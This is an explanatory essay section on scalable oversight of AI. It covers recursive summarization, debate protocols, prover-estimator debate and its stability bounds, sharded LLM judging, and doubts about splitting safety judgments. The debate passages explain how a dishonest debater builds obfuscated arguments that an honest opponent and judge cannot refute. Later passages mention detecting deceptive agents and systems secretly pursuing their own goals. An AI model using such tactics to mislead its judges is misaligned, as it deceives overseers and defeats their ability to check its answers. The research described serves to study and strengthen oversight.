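Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used decomposition both to produce summaries and to check them. They trained GPT-3 to summarize short sections of a novel, then to summarize the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. A person who hadn't read the book could rate each step by comparing a summary with the short text it was based on.

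The finished summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of summaries written by people for only about 5% of books.

Reading a passage in isolation can cause errors. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and a summary of that passage alone might report a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter shows that he was asking her to dance. A person who checked the summary against only that passage might well approve it. A detail can also seem trivial until a later chapter explains it, as often happens in mystery novels, and the summary of the earlier passage may already have left it out.

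Models can now read an entire novel at once, so summarizing one no longer requires this method. The same problem would arise with any material too large for one reader, human or AI.

### A flaw that nobody can find

The film-review experiment assumed that somebody would examine every step. Debate is supposed to make this unnecessary, because an honest opponent can point to the flawed step. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that the honest debater often could not do this. A dishonest debater can build what they call an obfuscated argument, which both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the mistake.

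Suppose the question is whether a very large number has any factors other than 1 and itself. A quick test can show that it does without finding them. The dishonest debater claims it has none, and splits this into two subclaims, that no prime factor is below some number X and that none is above it. At least one subclaim must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor, and for some numbers there is no publicly known fast way to do that. If the honest debater picks a range anyway, the dishonest one splits it again.

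Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this example, since proving that the test works is much easier than finding factors. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and these were harder to tell from honest ones. To build such an argument, a debater collects many independent subclaims, each of which is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong, about five out of ten subclaims will be false, but the debater can use all ten as premises without knowing which ones are false.

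The honest debater may also need a long argument, and the opponent can say that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then hears the same exchange whether the long argument is honest or dishonest. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments and found that the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater, which they considered unreasonable to expect.

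Judges who can recognize a flaw when they see it could find it by checking every step, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's short computation may become far too long to write out when broken into steps a person can judge. Checking steps at random isn't enough either, because if one step in 1,000 is wrong, a random check has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments that are small enough to search this way or that fail only if many steps are wrong.

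### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with a form of debate in which the honest opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim to debate further and must say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They continue until a human judges the last subclaim. The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of errors in the estimator's probabilities, or of inconsistencies between them at successive levels, and loses points for getting the direction wrong.

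Suppose a false claim rests on ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance and the main claim a 0% chance. These figures are consistent, because the estimator is sure that one of the ten is false. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

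0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

If the prover can't find a flaw either, it gains nothing from that flaw on average. As with List's two 70% premises, assigning probabilities makes it possible to reject a conclusion without rejecting any one premise.

The same freedom could help a dishonest estimator. If all ten subclaims are true, it can still say that one of them is probably false. Each of its estimates is then only 10 points off, although its verdict on the main claim is completely wrong. To win, an honest prover therefore needs an argument in which small errors about the parts can't cause a large error about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability. If each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then for every ε

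P(the final answer changes) ≤ ρ × ε

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Some values are:

| Argument | Smallest ρ |
|---|---|
| A majority of studies decides, and two-thirds support the claim | 4 |
| All ten steps must be true | 10 |
| A majority of studies decides, and 50 of 99 support the claim | 50 |
| All 100 steps must be true | 100 |

The proof that an honest prover can win assumes that the prover can find a stable argument and knows the right answer to every subclaim in it. If the prover can't find one, the protocol may reject a true claim, but it doesn't reward false ones. An honest estimator needs more computing power than the prover. The proof's upper limit on the extra computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten, so the method suits only a few subclaims at a time. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average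 over many questions, not for each one.

The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. A revision in July 2026 corrected the definition and the proof.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees. The opponent can win immediately by showing that an argument is too fragile, meaning its ρ exceeds a set limit. Otherwise, it disputes a subclaim picked at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument. If a model falsely reports that two-thirds of papers support its claim, at least a quarter of the papers it counts as support must be wrong or irrelevant, so a random pick from them finds one at least a quarter of the time. If it reports 50 out of 99, one bad paper could overturn the result, and the opponent might have to check all 50.

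With three levels of subclaims and a ρ of 4, the chance of catching a lie in one debate is at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, so about 290 debates would catch it 99% of the time. If each claim had 99 parts, checking everything would mean examining 99³, or about 970,000, subclaims. The guaranteed minimum chance of catching a lie applies to every individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for both models whatever the other does. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgments only as answers to questions and assumes nothing about how people reach them.

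These results are still mathematical. In their July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list experiments with language models as an open question. Li, Xun and colleagues cite debate experiments from 2023 and 2024, which predate both protocols, but they also point to a similar method in training for mathematical reasoning, in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism.

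### Split and whole judging compared

Researchers have more evidence about simpler ways of splitting up a judgment. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, compared a model that checked all the criteria for a piece of work in one call with the same model checking them in smaller groups, each in a separate call. They gave both methods the same total computing budget and measured agreement with human experts (1 is perfect):

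| Work under review | Judge | All criteria in one call | Criteria in separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attempt to replicate a research paper (116 criteria) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.598 | 0.789 |
| Legal documents | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.628 | 0.655 |
| Reports of clinical trials (22 questions) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.340 | 0.416 |

On the clinical trials, splitting up the criteria did not help the stronger models. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that splitting helps when a judge has more criteria than it can examine properly in one call. It can also partly make up for a weaker judge. On the replication attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.75 with the criteria split up, while the stronger Opus 4.6 scored 0.68 when it judged them all together. Opus also scored 0.75 when it had the full budget for its single call.

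Splitting judgments further sometimes lowered agreement. In one comparison, judging 32 criteria per call gave an agreement of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for one criterion per call, and used about one twenty-third as much input. Breaking single criteria into smaller checks helped on one set of work but lowered agreement in most other cases.

In these experiments, the researchers divided the list of questions but included all the evidence in every call, so no judge had to rely on a misleading quotation. Experts had also written the criteria in advance. The results therefore support giving a judge fewer questions at a time, but they don't show whether people who see only fragments can judge the whole.

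Other experiments suggest that splitting works best when the sub-questions ask for plain facts. In *FormalJudge* (2026), a small language model extracts facts from the record of an AI agent's actions, and a logic program combines them. With this method, a judge with 7 billion parameters detected deception by agents with 72 billion parameters much better than language models that judged the record directly. By contrast, the claim-by-claim checks in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* mostly did worse than a single overall verdict.

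The judge's ability matters too. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers either debated each other or worked through their disagreements one step at a time. The stepwise method improved results compared with debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but worsened them by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger groups. The comparison used only one pair of advisers.

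For human judges, the most detailed evidence comes from Su, Cardie and Healey (2025), in *Multi-Hop Question Answering*. They recruited 40 online workers to answer questions that required several facts, such as where a certain president was born. The workers also did each part of the process separately:

| Task | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the whole question | 80.2% | 97 seconds |
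| Split it into sub-questions | 78.2% | 20 seconds |
| Answer one sub-question | 84.1% | 139 seconds |
| Combine the sub-answers | 97.3% | 9 seconds |

People combined answers correctly 97.3% of the time but found single facts correctly only 84.1% of the time. Finding one fact was nearly as hard as answering the whole question directly, which people did correctly 80.2% of the time, and it took longer. If errors were independent and any error spoiled the result, someone given the right two sub-questions would reach the right final answer 0.841² × 0.973, or 69%, of the time. That is below the rate for answering directly, even without counting mistakes in splitting the question. The estimate is rough because the same person's errors may be related. These questions were also easy enough for people to answer directly, whereas proposals for scalable oversight concern questions that are too hard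 for that.

### Can important judgments be split at all?

Christiano and colleagues argued in 2018 that complex tasks can probably be split, because organizations often outperform individuals. Copies of a model should also be easier to coordinate than people, since they have no office politics or conflicting interests. *AGISF Week 4* gives the moon landing as an example of something an organization achieved that no individual could have.

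The same text gives two reasons to doubt that this applies to every task. Some problems have steps that must happen in order, and in 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a large team of amateurs who played together online. Neither reason is decisive. Christiano and colleagues allow copies of a model to work one after another, so a fixed order is no obstacle. The amateurs chose their moves by vote, which combines many opinions on the same question rather than dividing it into easier ones.

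In an early experiment with GPT-3, the research group EleutherAI found that working step by step raised the model's accuracy on simple nested arithmetic from 15% to 66%. On word problems with five possible answers, it scored about 22% whether or not it worked in steps, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. The worked examples for the word problems left out some of the reasoning needed to choose the right calculation. GPT-3 is far behind current models, but the difference between dividing a calculation into steps and working out which calculation to do remains relevant.

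By 2020, Christiano had become more doubtful about checking judgments in this way. Barnes and Christiano wrote that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough to verify. Years of experience may justify an expert's 90% confidence even if the expert can't write out an argument that a layperson could check. If an AI system's knowledge is like this, splitting its argument into steps may leave out the real reason for its answer.

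Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that a computer could check mathematical proofs, which fail if one step is wrong, while debate could handle scientific claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. They present this as a possibility, and they don't know how many real questions have stable arguments.

Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the original debate proposal, the prover-estimator paper and the more skeptical *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The last paper considers how researchers would decide whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. They could split the question into many experiments, but someone would still have to judge what each experiment shows about the system's behavior in the real world. It is an open question whether those judgments are any easier than the original one.

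Bowkis and colleagues also worry about the rule for combining sub-answers. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being safe before testing, and it passes three tests, each of which a safe system is nine times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. If the tests are independent, the odds of safety are now 729 to 1 (9³), and the remaining risk is about 0.14%. If the tests share a weakness, so that any system that passes one will pass the others, the same three results give odds of only 9 to 1, and the risk is 10%.

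Debate protocols don't remove this problem. Li, Xun and colleagues assume that everyone agrees at the start on a rule for combining sub-answers, and that the rule gives the right answer whenever the sub-answers are right. For a question like whether a new AI system is safe, finding such a rule may require the same judgment that the supervisor couldn't make. Engineers on a moon program can test a rocket and correct their mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that releasing an AI system to test its safety could itself cause the disaster.
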